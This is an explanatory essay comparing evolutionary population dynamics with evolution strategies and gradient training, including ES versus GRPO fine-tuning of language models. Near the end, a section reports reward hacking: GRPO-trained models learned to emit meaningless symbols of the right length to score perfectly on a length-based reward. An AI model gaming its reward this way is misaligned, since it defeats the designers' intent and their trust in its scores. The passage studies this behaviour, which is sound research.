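In one of Weissman and colleagues' test cases, the mutation rates μ₀ and μ₁ are 10^−5 and 10^−6, X alone lowers fitness by 0.7%, and the combination of X and Y raises it by 10%. For a population of 100,000, the formula gives a waiting time of 70,000 generations, with only about 140 organisms having X at any moment. If X and Y had to occur in the same generation, the wait would be 10 million generations, so the brief survival of unfit lineages makes crossing more than 100 times faster. The team ran 500 simulations for each of many settings, and the results agreed closely with their theory.

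The chance that a particular X mutant takes over this whole population is less than 1 in 10^300, so a walker that uses Kimura's acceptance rule with N = 100,000 would never cross in practice. The walker models only takeovers, but the population it is supposed to represent crosses regularly by tunnelling, which doesn't require X to take over.

Small populations can cross faster than medium-sized ones. With the same mutation rates and fitnesses, and assuming that X never mutates back, a population of 100 takes about 240,000 generations because X can easily take over by luck. A population of 900 takes several million because it is too large for X to take over easily and too small to produce many carriers. Above that size, the wait gets shorter in proportion to the population.

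If X has no effect on its own, its lineage can sometimes drift to a large size, which makes crossing much easier. In that case, if each further mutation has a one-in-a-million chance per generation and the final advantage is 10%, requiring three mutations instead of two makes a given lineage only about 18 times less likely to succeed. This estimate requires a population well above 56,000.

Real populations often have easier options than crossing a valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) models a population that can either cross a valley to a large advantage or take an immediate mutation with a smaller one. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the immediate gain, even if it leads to a dead end. Smaller and larger populations cross the valley more often. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody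 knows how common such valleys are in nature, so it's unclear how much of evolution depends on them.

A single walker can also cross a valley if its rule lets it accept losses often enough. But it has to give up its current position to do so, and the same rule also lets it leave good peaks. A program could avoid this by saving its old position before exploring, but it would then be holding more than one variant.

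### Types that cannot replace each other

So far, each variant's fitness has been a fixed number. But being rare can itself be an advantage, as with the sex ratio, and this can keep two types in a population indefinitely.

Suppose one type of bacterium lives on sugar and releases a waste product, while another type lives on the waste. Each waste-eater has plenty of food when its type is rare, but goes hungry when its type is common. If x is the waste-eaters' share of the population, their advantage over the sugar-eaters might be 10% × (1 − 2x). At a share of 10%, they have an 8% advantage and become more common, while at 80% they have a 6% disadvantage and become rarer. At 50%, the two types are equally fit, and selection moves the share back toward 50% whenever it drifts away.

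A walker can't hold this mixture, because its share of waste-eaters is always either 0% or 100%. If it holds a sugar-eater, a waste-eating mutant would be fitter, so it switches. A sugar-eating mutant would then be fitter, so it switches back, and it can alternate this way forever. By the strict test, then, the population is essential here, unless a single genotype encodes the mixture by making its carriers develop at random into one type or the other.

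*Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* describes a laboratory population with two lineages, SS and FS. A mutation, wecF-244, quickly spread to every member of the FS lineage, so it must have had a strong advantage. Its frequency in the whole population then levelled off or even declined. No fitter mutation had appeared elsewhere, so clonal interference does not explain this. The best explanation is that the FS lineage lost its advantage as it became more common.

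Biologists usually assume that a mutation's advantage stays the same as it spreads, and that exceptions are rare in simple laboratory environments. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* argues that this assumption leaves out how organisms change the environment they share with their competitors.

### Broad peaks and narrow peaks

At high mutation rates, a variant's success depends on how well its mutated offspring do, and not just on its own fitness. Suppose a variant on a narrow fitness peak leaves 2 offspring, but any mutation kills them. Another variant, on a broad peak, leaves only 1.5 offspring, but just one mutation in five is fatal and the others have no effect. If each offspring has m new mutations on average, scattered at random, then the number of surviving offspring per parent is

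narrow peak: 2e^(−m)

broad peak: 1.5e^(−0.2m)

With m = 0.1, the variant on the higher, narrow peak leaves 1.81 survivors and the one on the broad peak leaves 1.47, so the narrow-peak variant wins. With m = 0.5, they leave 1.21 and 1.36, and the broad-peak variant wins. They leave equal numbers at about m = 0.36. A variant that leaves fewer offspring can displace one that leaves more if mutations harm it less, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

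A walker in the SSWM regime hardly shows this effect, because almost all copies in that regime are exact. It spends some extra time on broad peaks, but only because they contain more genotypes. This preference is weak under the e^(λNF) rule from the previous section. In a population of 10,000, a fitness advantage of 0.07% outweighs a thousand times as many genotypes.

A process with only one lasting variant can still favour broad peaks if it scores each position by the average fitness of many altered copies. Evolution strategies train neural networks this way and tend to find robust weights. The copies only have to exist long enough to be scored, and they don't have to reproduce.

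### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

Biologists can watch several of these mechanisms in an experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988. As he describes in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* live in separate flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Six populations descend from one strain and six from another that differs only in a harmless marker. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh food, where it grows 100-fold in about 6.7 generations. The bacteria don't exchange genes, and new mutations supply all the variation, so the experiment tests interference and coexistence but not adaptation from an initial stock of variants.

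The researchers regularly freeze samples, which lets them later trace how each mutation spread. In *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015) tracked 42 mutations through the first 20,000 generations of one population, Ara−1. *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* recounts in its summary of the study that lineages with several mutations each competed, and whole sets of mutations took over together. Frequency-dependent selection also affected which sets spread. If this population had behaved like a single walker, its mutations would have taken over one at a time.

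*The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) extended this to all twelve populations, sampling DNA every 500 generations and tracking more than 33,000 mutations. Several beneficial mutations were usually competing at once, and in most of the populations, separate lineages coexisted for long periods while each continued to evolve.

The bacteria kept adapting even though the flasks and the food stayed the same. In *New discovery challenges long-held evolutionary theory* (2017), McDonald offers one explanation, which is that the bacteria change their own environment as they evolve. This drives further evolution, so they may never stop adapting. A walker on a fixed landscape would eventually run out of improvements, but here the landscape changes with the population.

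The experiment's best-known innovation, the ability to use citrate as food when oxygen is present, appeared in only one of the twelve flasks, after more than 30,000 generations. The growth medium contains citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it under those conditions. Weissman and colleagues mention citrate use as an example of a trait that may need several mutations, each useless or harmful without the others. It is weaker evidence for tunnelling in particular. An early mutation could have taken over because it was useful for some other reason or because it was carried along with a beneficial one, and the whole population would then have moved together, as a single walker does.

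### Five properties to look for

These mechanisms provide a checklist for other search processes, including the methods that train neural networks:

1. **Standing variation.** The process holds variants that are of no use now but would help if conditions changed.
2. **Competing lineages.** Improvements arise in several lineages at once and compete, unless the process can combine them.
3. **Valley crossing.** A minority can get worse on the way to something better while the majority stays where it is.
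4. **Lasting coexistence.** Different variants persist together because each does better when it is rare.
5. **Survival of the flattest.** A variant's success depends on how well its altered copies do, so a robust variant can beat one with a higher score.

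## How does a population find the gradient without computing it?

If the models in a population differ at random, the ones that score higher will tend to have moved in directions that raise the score. The population's scores therefore contain information about the gradient, even when nobody calculates it.

The two-weight example from the first section shows how to estimate the gradient from a population's scores. The gradient of the loss at (1, 1) was (−2, −4). If the score is minus the loss, the four models around that point, at (1.1, 1.1), (0.9, 1.1), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9), score −1.445, −1.805, −2.205 and −2.645. The two models with the higher first weight average −1.825, and the two with the lower first weight average −2.225. Raising the first weight by 0.2 therefore raises the average score by 0.4, which is a slope of 2. The same comparison for the second weight gives a slope of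 4. The estimated gradient of the score is (2, 4), which is exactly the direction SGD would take.

Copying the best models moved both weights by the same amount, but using all four scores also shows that the second weight matters twice as much as the first.

### The identity and the algorithm

Evolution strategies (ES) do this with random changes to every weight at once. Let θ be the current weights, F the score, and ε a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one for each weight. A perturbed copy of the model has weights θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the changes. If J(θ) is the average score of all such copies, then

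gradient of J = (1/σ) × average of [F(θ + σε) × ε]

The identity can be derived for a single weight, with x as the copy's value of that weight. J is the sum of F(x) over all values of x, weighted by how likely each one is under a bell curve centred on θ. Moving θ changes only these likelihoods, not F(x) at any given x. The slope of each likelihood with respect to θ is the likelihood times (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Putting this into the sum gives the identity, and the same argument works for each weight separately.

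The derivation never differentiates F, so the score can have jumps. Suppose a game's score is 1 if a weight exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. At a weight of 2 the slope is zero, which gives a gradient method no direction to move in. But with σ = 1, about 16% of the copies score 1, and moving the centre upwards raises that share at a rate of 0.24 per unit.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used the identity to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each step of their algorithm goes as follows:

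1. Draw N random perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N.
2. Score each copy θ + σε_i to get F_i.
3. Replace θ with θ + α × (1/Nσ) × the sum of F_i ε_i, where α is the learning rate.
4. Start again from the new θ with new perturbations.

They also tested perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, so that anything affecting both scores equally would cancel. They replaced the raw scores with ranks so that a single outlier couldn't dominate a step.

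The method is easy to spread over many computers. If each machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so the machines only need to exchange scores. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. With about the same amount of computation, ES did better than a standard reinforcement learning method's published results on 23 Atari games and worse on 28.

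### What an estimate costs

With a limited number of perturbations, the estimate is noisy. The noise is easiest to calculate when the score is linear, so that F(θ + σε) = F(θ) + σ(g·ε), where g is the true gradient. Once we subtract F(θ) and divide by σ, each perturbation contributes (g·ε)ε to the estimate.

Choose the axes so that g points along the first one. The contribution is then the length of g times the list (ε₁², ε₁ε₂, …, ε₁ε_d), where d is the number of weights. The first entry has mean 1 and variance 2. The other d − 1 entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are pure noise. The variances add up to d + 1, and averaging N independent perturbations divides this by N:

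variance of the estimate = (d + 1)/N × |g|²

cosine with the true gradient ≈ 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/N)

A cosine of 1 means the estimate points exactly along the gradient, and a cosine of 0 means the two are at right angles. With 1,000 weights, the cosine is about 0.1 for 10 perturbations, 0.3 for 100, 0.7 for 1,000 and 0.95 for 10,000.

Gradient training needs much less computation than ES. Backpropagation finds the exact slope of the batch loss for every weight in one backward pass. This pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, by the rule of thumb in *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025). An SGD step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward runs, whatever the number of weights, while ES needs 1,000 forward runs to get within 45 degrees of the gradient of a 1,000-weight model.

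Changing one weight at a time would measure the slope more accurately than random perturbations do, giving the exact gradient of this linear score after 1,001 runs. But if the scores are noisy, the noise easily hides the effect of one small change, whereas randomly perturbing all the weights makes every run informative about all of them.

### Matching SGD on handwritten digits

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how closely ES follows the gradient on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their network had 3,274,634 weights. At each step they scored 10,000 perturbed copies of it on a batch of 50 images and compared the resulting gradient estimate with the exact gradient for that batch.

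The correlation averaged only 3.9%, but after 2,000 steps ES recognised 96.99% of the test images, compared with 98.69% for SGD. The variance formula also predicts a correlation of 3.9% if the copies formed 5,000 mirrored pairs.

Such a poor estimate can work because its errors are independent from one step to the next. If the slope stays roughly the same for 100 steps, the useful part of the movement grows 100-fold, while the noise grows only about 10-fold. SGD's steps were also inconsistent in Kucharavy and colleagues' experiment, where the exact gradients of two different batches had a correlation of just 39%.

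To predict the effect of larger populations, Zhang and colleagues ran SGD with artificial noise, tuned to give the same correlation as ES. Its learning curve nearly matched that of ES on the same sequence of batches, including the small ups and downs. Those fluctuations must therefore come mainly from the batches, so ES has the structured noise that nostalgebraist found missing from Sourbut's model.

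With a correlation of 20%, the noisy SGD reached 98.99% accuracy after 40,000 steps, close to ordinary SGD's 99.11%. ES needed about 274,000 copies per step to reach that correlation. If one SGD step takes as much computation as three forward runs, ES would need about 90,000 times as much computation as SGD for nearly the same result. The gap is smaller in reinforcement learning, because gradient methods there also have to estimate the slope from noisy trials.

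The formula can make ES look worse than it is. Salimans and colleagues point out that if every input to a linear model appears twice, the number of weights doubles but the problem gets no harder, once the noise and learning rate are scaled to match. The estimate now contains noise in directions that don't affect the output, which lowers the cosine without slowing learning. This noise still moves the weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) shows for a quadratic score that the weights wander along perfectly flat directions under ES but stay put along them under gradient ascent. The same wandering occurs when ES trains language models.

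### Cheaper copies

Much larger populations have since become practical. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, and ordinary ES needs that many random numbers for each copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents EGGROLL, a method that multiplies a random column by a random row instead, which takes only 8,192 random numbers. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations, and one experiment used 1,048,576 copies per step.

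Perturbations of this kind are "rank one", meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. They make up a vanishingly small part of all possible changes to the matrix, so one might expect them to give a much worse estimate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the cost. For a linear score, a matrix with m rows and n columns, and N mirrored pairs,

variance = [mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r]/N × |g|²

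where r is the number of column-times-row products that make up each perturbation. The first part, mn + 1, is the d + 1 of ordinary ES. For the 4,096-wide matrix with r = 1, the extra part adds only 0.098%.

The penalty is visible in small matrices. Kaya and Hashemi perturbed 16 × 16 blocks of a language model, for which the formula predicts about 26% more error at rank one. They measured 26% in one block. When they averaged 8,192 pairs, the result had a cosine of 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation. Sampling noise alone would lower the cosine to 0.98, so the average direction was hardly different from the true one.

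This isn't guaranteed in general. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a score on which rank-one updates move away from a maximum instead of towards it. That can't happen if the score is quadratic over the range of the perturbations, because the average update is then exactly the gradient.

They also found a more efficient replacement for mirrored pairs: comparing each copy's score with the average of all the others. Every run can then test a new direction, and the squared error fell by about half for the same number of runs. The number of copies needed for a given accuracy still grows with d, the number of weights, even with low-rank perturbations, which let each copy run with less compute.

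### Progress when every copy is worse

ES can improve a model even if none of the perturbations produces a better one, though Salimans and colleagues thought it crucial that some occasionally do. Natural selection, by contrast, can't improve a population if every mutant is worse than its parent.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 60,000-weight network on MNIST with 16 perturbed copies per step. Early on, some copies scored better than the current model. For most of the run, almost none did, yet the model kept improving. They first noticed this pattern in language models.

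With many weights, random perturbations all have nearly the same length, about σ√d. Near a good solution, the score curves downwards in many directions, so each copy loses about the same amount from that distance alone. Suppose every copy loses 5 points this way, and the slope adds or subtracts about 1 point depending on the copy's direction. Nearly all the copies will then score between 3 and 7 points below the current model, but the ones that lost only 4 still show which way the slope rises.

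The update can use this information because it moves a shorter distance. The gain from the slope is proportional to the distance, while the loss from curvature grows with its square. If a copy gained 1 point from the slope and lost 5 from curvature, moving a tenth as far in the same direction would gain 0.1 and lose 0.05.

Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of 30 copies, with the step shortened in this way. A language model still improved, but less than with the usual weighted average. The best of 30 random directions typically has a cosine of about 2/√d with the gradient, while the weighted average of all 30 has a cosine of about √30/√d, or 5.5/√d. A copy that scores badly is as useful for this average as one that scores well, because the update moves away from it.

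With smaller perturbations, more copies beat the current model, but training was slower because noise in the scores hid the differences between copies. The copies are therefore better understood as measurements than as candidate replacements for the model.

### The average score of a cloud

The identity gives the gradient of J, the average score of the copies, not of F, the score of the model at the centre. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) argued that this leads ES to different solutions. A finite-difference method estimates a slope by comparing scores at points a tiny distance apart. ES instead moves a cloud of models towards a region where their average score is high, which favours weights that tolerate perturbation.

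Suppose a one-weight model's score has two bell-shaped peaks, one with a height of 2 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.1, and the other with a height of 1.5 and a width of 0.5. A cloud with σ = 0.01 averages 1.99 on the narrow peak and 1.50 on the broad one. With σ = 0.1, the averages are 1.41 and 1.47, so the lower peak now has the higher value under the ES objective. Survival of the flattest favors broader peaks in the same way, but in ES this preference is part of the objective.

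On artificial two-weight landscapes, Lehman and colleagues found cases where the cloud helps and cases where it hurts. With a large σ, ES crossed a gap where the score was zero, because some of the copies landed on the far side, and it did not move when nothing lay beyond the gap. Gradient steps with momentum, which continue in the direction of earlier steps, crossed the gap but also moved into the zero-score region when nothing lay beyond it. On a ridge that got higher as it narrowed, a wide cloud stopped early. Around a ring of high scores with a hole in the middle, the cloud settled with its centre in the hole, so the one model ES keeps was among the worst.

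To see whether this matters in larger networks, Lehman and colleagues trained controllers with about 167,000 weights for the simulated humanoid. They compared ES with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best models and mutates copies of them. The controllers they compared all scored about 6,000. They made 1,000 random perturbations of each controller and divided the median perturbed score by the original score. Over ten runs per method, the ES controllers kept a significantly larger share of their original score.

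The genetic algorithm had trained with perturbations only about a ninth as large, because larger ones destabilised it, but its controllers were less robust even to perturbations of that smaller size. TRPO never perturbs weights, yet its controllers were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, so perturbation during training isn't the only source of robustness. Lehman and colleagues left open whether tolerance to random changes in weights helps with anything else, such as unfamiliar situations.

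Two later proofs limit this argument. Sarkar and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of scores, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The length of a perturbation, σ√d, then shrinks to zero, and so does the difference between the cloud and its centre.

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, proved that ES and a random-direction version of finite differences become alike as the number of weights grows, even if σ doesn't shrink. Finite differences divide by the length of each perturbation, but with many weights the lengths are nearly equal, so the division rescales every term by almost the same amount. Both estimates match the slope at the centre only if σ is small. If σ is large, finite differences, like ES, follow the slope of the cloud's average score.

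These proofs are compatible with the humanoid result. With σ = 0.02 and 167,000 weights, each copy was about 8 units from the centre, far enough to ruin many of the controllers from the other two methods. Robustness therefore depends on the size of the perturbations. The number of copies, N, affects how accurately ES estimates the gradient of J, but it doesn't change J.

A method that tests just one mirrored pair per step should then have a similar preference. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proved that it does for convex and sufficiently smooth losses. Among equally good solutions, the standard two-point method favours those with the smallest total curvature.

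### Copies without descendants

ES scores many variants at each step, and their relative scores determine what happens next. The genetic algorithm in the humanoid experiment also worked this way, but its best 5% survived and became parents. In ES, no variant survives. If one is far better than the rest, the centre only moves some way towards it. Zhang, Clune and Stanley call the variants "pseudo-offspring" for this reason.

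The copies don't need to exist at the same time. One computer could generate a perturbation from its seed, score the perturbed model, save the score and erase the copy before making the next. After N runs, it could regenerate the perturbations one by one and use the saved scores to compute the update. Apart from rounding, the new weights would be the same as if the copies had run in parallel. The population is therefore incidental to ES by the test in the first section, although running the copies in parallel saves a lot of time.

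The variation in the cloud is also not standing variation, because ES draws new samples around a single point at each step. Some related methods also adjust the cloud's shape, and *Direct From Darwin* (2026) notes that natural evolution strategies follow the natural gradient. The shape can then reflect which directions worked before, but these methods still store only a centre and a shape, and no sampled variant leaves descendants of its own.

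## Do language models trained by a population method come out different?

Evolution strategies (ES) carry only one model from each step to the next, but that model might still differ from one that gradient training would produce. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026 by fine-tuning language models, which means training an already trained model further on a particular task. They mostly compared ES with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (RL) that scores several answers to each question against their average and then follows a gradient.

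### Accuracy on the trained task

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) applied ES to all the weights of seven models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights each. They scored only 30 perturbed copies per step, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used 10,000 for a network with about 3 million weights. Each copy always generated the most probable next word, so only the differences in their weights could cause differences in their scores.

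The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 49 − (73 − 41) = 17. Each model trained on 200 puzzles for 500 steps and then tried 2,000 others. The RL runs used PPO, GRPO and a variant called Dr.GRPO, with the same total number of scored answers as ES. The models solved these percentages of the test puzzles:

| Model | Before training | Best RL result | ES |
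|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES did best on every model with the same settings. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and one implementation of GRPO for each model. However, on six of the seven models, the best RL result came from a different implementation, which ran with its default settings.

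Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code but got a different ranking. They trained two of the same models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on Countdown and three sets of maths problems. GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points, though for Llama on Countdown it scored 37.6% to ES's 15.2%.

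Much of the disagreement is about how well GRPO does. On Countdown, GRPO brought the Qwen model to 27.8% in Qiu and colleagues' paper and to 56.4% in Abdi and colleagues'. Abdi and colleagues reported the peak accuracy of each run, which makes both methods look better, but the gap between the two GRPO results is still larger than any gap between ES and RL in the table. Countdown scores therefore depend at least as much on how well GRPO is set up as on the choice between GRPO and ES.

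In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan compared the methods on Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion weights. They trained it separately on Countdown, maths, chemistry questions and BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short texts. After 100 steps, ES was slightly ahead of GRPO on three tasks and behind on chemistry, by 68.1% to 74.9%. After 300 steps, it was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. But ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300. The two methods can evidently reach similar accuracy, and there isn't good evidence that either is better in general.

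### How far the weights moved

The weights themselves differed greatly. Hoy and colleagues next trained the model on all four tasks in succession, with 100 ES steps per task, and measured the straight-line distance from the original weights after each one. The ES model was between 87 and 107 times as far from its starting point as the GRPO model. GRPO left about 88% of the weights virtually unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them. The ES and GRPO changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine between 0.0001 and 0.0003.

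Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Before each update, ES rescales its N scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Z_i is the rescaled score of copy i, and ε_i is the random number that perturbed a particular weight in that copy, then the update changes the weight by

(α/N) × the sum of Z_i ε_i

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the weight has no effect on the score. The numbers ε_i are then unrelated to the scores, and the change is pure chance. Its variance is (α²/N²) times the sum of the Z_i². Because of the rescaling, that sum is always N, so the variance is α²/N per step. If nearly all of the model's d weights behave like this, then after T steps

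squared distance from the start ≈ α²dT/N

Nothing in this formula needs fitting to the data. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and d is about 4 billion, so the squared distance should grow by 75 per step. Working out the square roots by hand gives the predictions below:

| ES steps | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance at the same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
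| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

In separate runs of 500 steps on one task, the squared distance grew at 96% of the predicted rate in the Qwen model and 102% in a Llama model. The weights that did not follow the prediction were in small groups that rescale signals inside the network. Many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as they would if the score depended on them.

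For 30 copies and 4 billion weights, the cosine formula from the previous section gives a cosine of about 0.00009 between each update and the gradient. ES can still learn because almost all of the error in each update lies in directions that barely affect the score.

ES travels so far because its population is very small, and a larger one would reduce the random walk. The useful part of an update is an average over copies, so its expected size hardly depends on the population size N, while the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With the same learning rate and the million or so copies per step that EGGROLL has used, the distance from the random walk after 100 steps would be about 187 times smaller, at roughly 0.5, which is less than GRPO moves.

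Taking more, smaller steps would have the same effect as adding copies to each step. If the slope changes little, taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate gives the same useful movement. The squared length of the random walk is proportional to α²T/N, where α is the learning rate, T is the number of steps and N is the number of copies per step, so it falls by a factor of ten, just as it would with ten times as many copies per step. For a given amount of useful movement, the size of the random walk therefore depends on the total number of copies the run scores.

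### Do the solutions differ apart from the noise?

Hoy and colleagues' theory treats the ES solution as roughly the gradient solution plus noise in flat directions. If that were literally true of these runs, ES would have moved 1 unit along GRPO's path and about 87 units at right angles to it. The cosine after the first task would then be about 1/87, or 0.011. They measured 0.0001, which is about a hundred times smaller. (They note that the measurement fits their theory if about 100 directions matter for the task. But that estimate uses only the number of directions and leaves out the measured lengths.)

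ES could not have made 1 unit of useful movement in 100 steps. The rescaled scores and the perturbations in any direction both have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of their product can't exceed 1. The expected update therefore has length at most α, and 100 such updates add up to at most 0.075 units. With that small systematic movement, ES reached about 75% on Countdown, slightly more than GRPO.

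Either most of GRPO's movement was unnecessary for its accuracy, or ES improved the model along different directions. The measurements don't distinguish between the two. Noise explains why ES moved so far but doesn't fully explain why the two solutions have so little in common.

Still, no region of bad models separates the two solutions. Hoy and colleagues blended the ES and GRPO weights in three proportions, and the blends' accuracy was close to or above a linear interpolation between the accuracies of the two models. This is unsurprising, because the random walk means that most of the line between the models runs in directions that don't affect the tasks. GRPO also barely moved from the starting point, so a blend is much like the ES model with its movement partly undone.

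### Forgetting other skills

A weight that has no effect on Countdown may still matter for something else. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy was near its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

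The random walk would produce this. Rescaling always gives the scores the same spread, so the random part of each update stays as large when there is nothing left to learn. In Hoy and colleagues' single-task runs, by contrast, GRPO's movement levelled off within about 50 steps. They also found that 300 ES steps per task badly damaged what the model had learned on earlier tasks, while 100 steps did much less harm.

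Qiu and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that ES preserves a model's existing abilities well. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers and measured KL divergence, which is how much the probabilities of the model's answers changed. In its two best settings, ES had an average divergence of 0.27 and 0.81 from the original model, compared with 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO. But they measured this on eight simple questions, such as the capital of France, that were similar to the training task.

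Hoy and colleagues also measured the change on other tasks. After Countdown training, the median divergence on Countdown itself was 0.20 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues, but on chemistry questions it was 0.14 for ES and 0.01 for GRPO. Both claims can therefore be true, since ES can change a model less on the task it is learning and more on other tasks.

The effect on broader tests was mixed. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES but risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 81.9% with ES and fell to 78.4% with GRPO. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a drop of 3.7 points is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. IFEval has only 541, and its changes are small enough that chance could explain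 them.

"Catastrophic forgetting" seems too strong a name for this, at least at 100 steps per task. ES noise also does fairly little harm for the distance it moves the model. When Hoy and colleagues pushed the final models further along each method's direction of change, general ability fell about as fast per unit of distance along the ES direction as along a random one, and faster along GRPO's. ES does more damage because it moves the model so much further. If so, larger populations or smaller learning rates should reduce the forgetting. All three groups used a population of 30 for ES, so their experiments don't test whether a larger population would help.

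### Reward hacking and steadier runs

Qiu and colleagues also reported that ES was less prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In the experiment on short answers, the score depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one, so nonsense of the right length scored perfectly. GRPO sometimes learned to write meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. ES never learned to do this, even though it had no such penalty.

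Qiu and colleagues build their explanation on Lehman and colleagues' argument that ES favours weights that tolerate perturbation. A trick would have to keep working when the weights change at random, and Qiu and colleagues expect most to be too fragile. If they are right, the protection comes from the size of the perturbations, not the number of copies.

Qiu and colleagues also mention another possible explanation. GRPO picks each word partly at random during training, so it can produce an odd symbol by chance, get a high score and learn to repeat it. The ES copies always pick the most probable word. Because the experiment changed both the training method and how words were picked, we can't tell which caused the difference. It was also very small, with one model, two training questions and four runs per setting. The result is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't justify choosing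 ES as a safer way to train.

The claim that ES gives steadier results comes from the same experiment. Qiu and colleagues report that the final score varied 15.5 times as much between GRPO runs as between ES runs. That ratio compares the least steady GRPO setting (standard deviation 0.062) with the steadiest ES setting (0.004). For the settings with the highest average scores, the standard deviations are 0.038 for GRPO and 0.008 for ES, a ratio of about 5.

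In Hoy and colleagues' results, maths accuracy just after maths training also varied less between ES runs than between GRPO runs, but much of the variation probably comes from how they measured accuracy. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points with ES and 5.9 with GRPO. The scores they list for the model before any training already varied by 0.35 points in the ES runs and 4.0 in the GRPO runs, and training can't have caused that difference. By the end of the sequence, Countdown accuracy varied more between the ES runs than between the GRPO runs.

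### Good models near the starting weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made copies of pretrained models, randomly perturbed all the weights of each copy in a single step, and checked how many copies were better than the original at a given task. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of copies that beat the original by a given margin rose with model size.

The good copies were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies of each model on seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. A copy that ranked high on one task often did poorly on another, and the rankings differed more between tasks in larger models. This resembles standing variation in one respect, since a copy that is useless for the current task may be useful for another.

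They used these copies in a simple method called RandOpt:

1. Make N randomly perturbed copies of the pretrained model.
2. Score each one on a small set of training examples.
3. Keep the best K and let them vote on the answer to each new question.

RandOpt took 3.2 minutes to bring OLMo-3, a 7-billion-weight model, to 70% on Countdown, using 2,000 copies, 50 voters and 200 processors. Across a range of models and tasks, RandOpt with 50 voters mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same amount of training computation.

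Much of that success comes from voting. In the main comparison, PPO and GRPO models gave only one answer per question, and RandOpt did considerably worse when it kept only the single best copy. When Gan and Isola also took a vote over 50 answers from the other methods' models, those models reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3.

The gains were also partly superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-weight model's score to 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. GRPO's gains had a similar mixture of causes.

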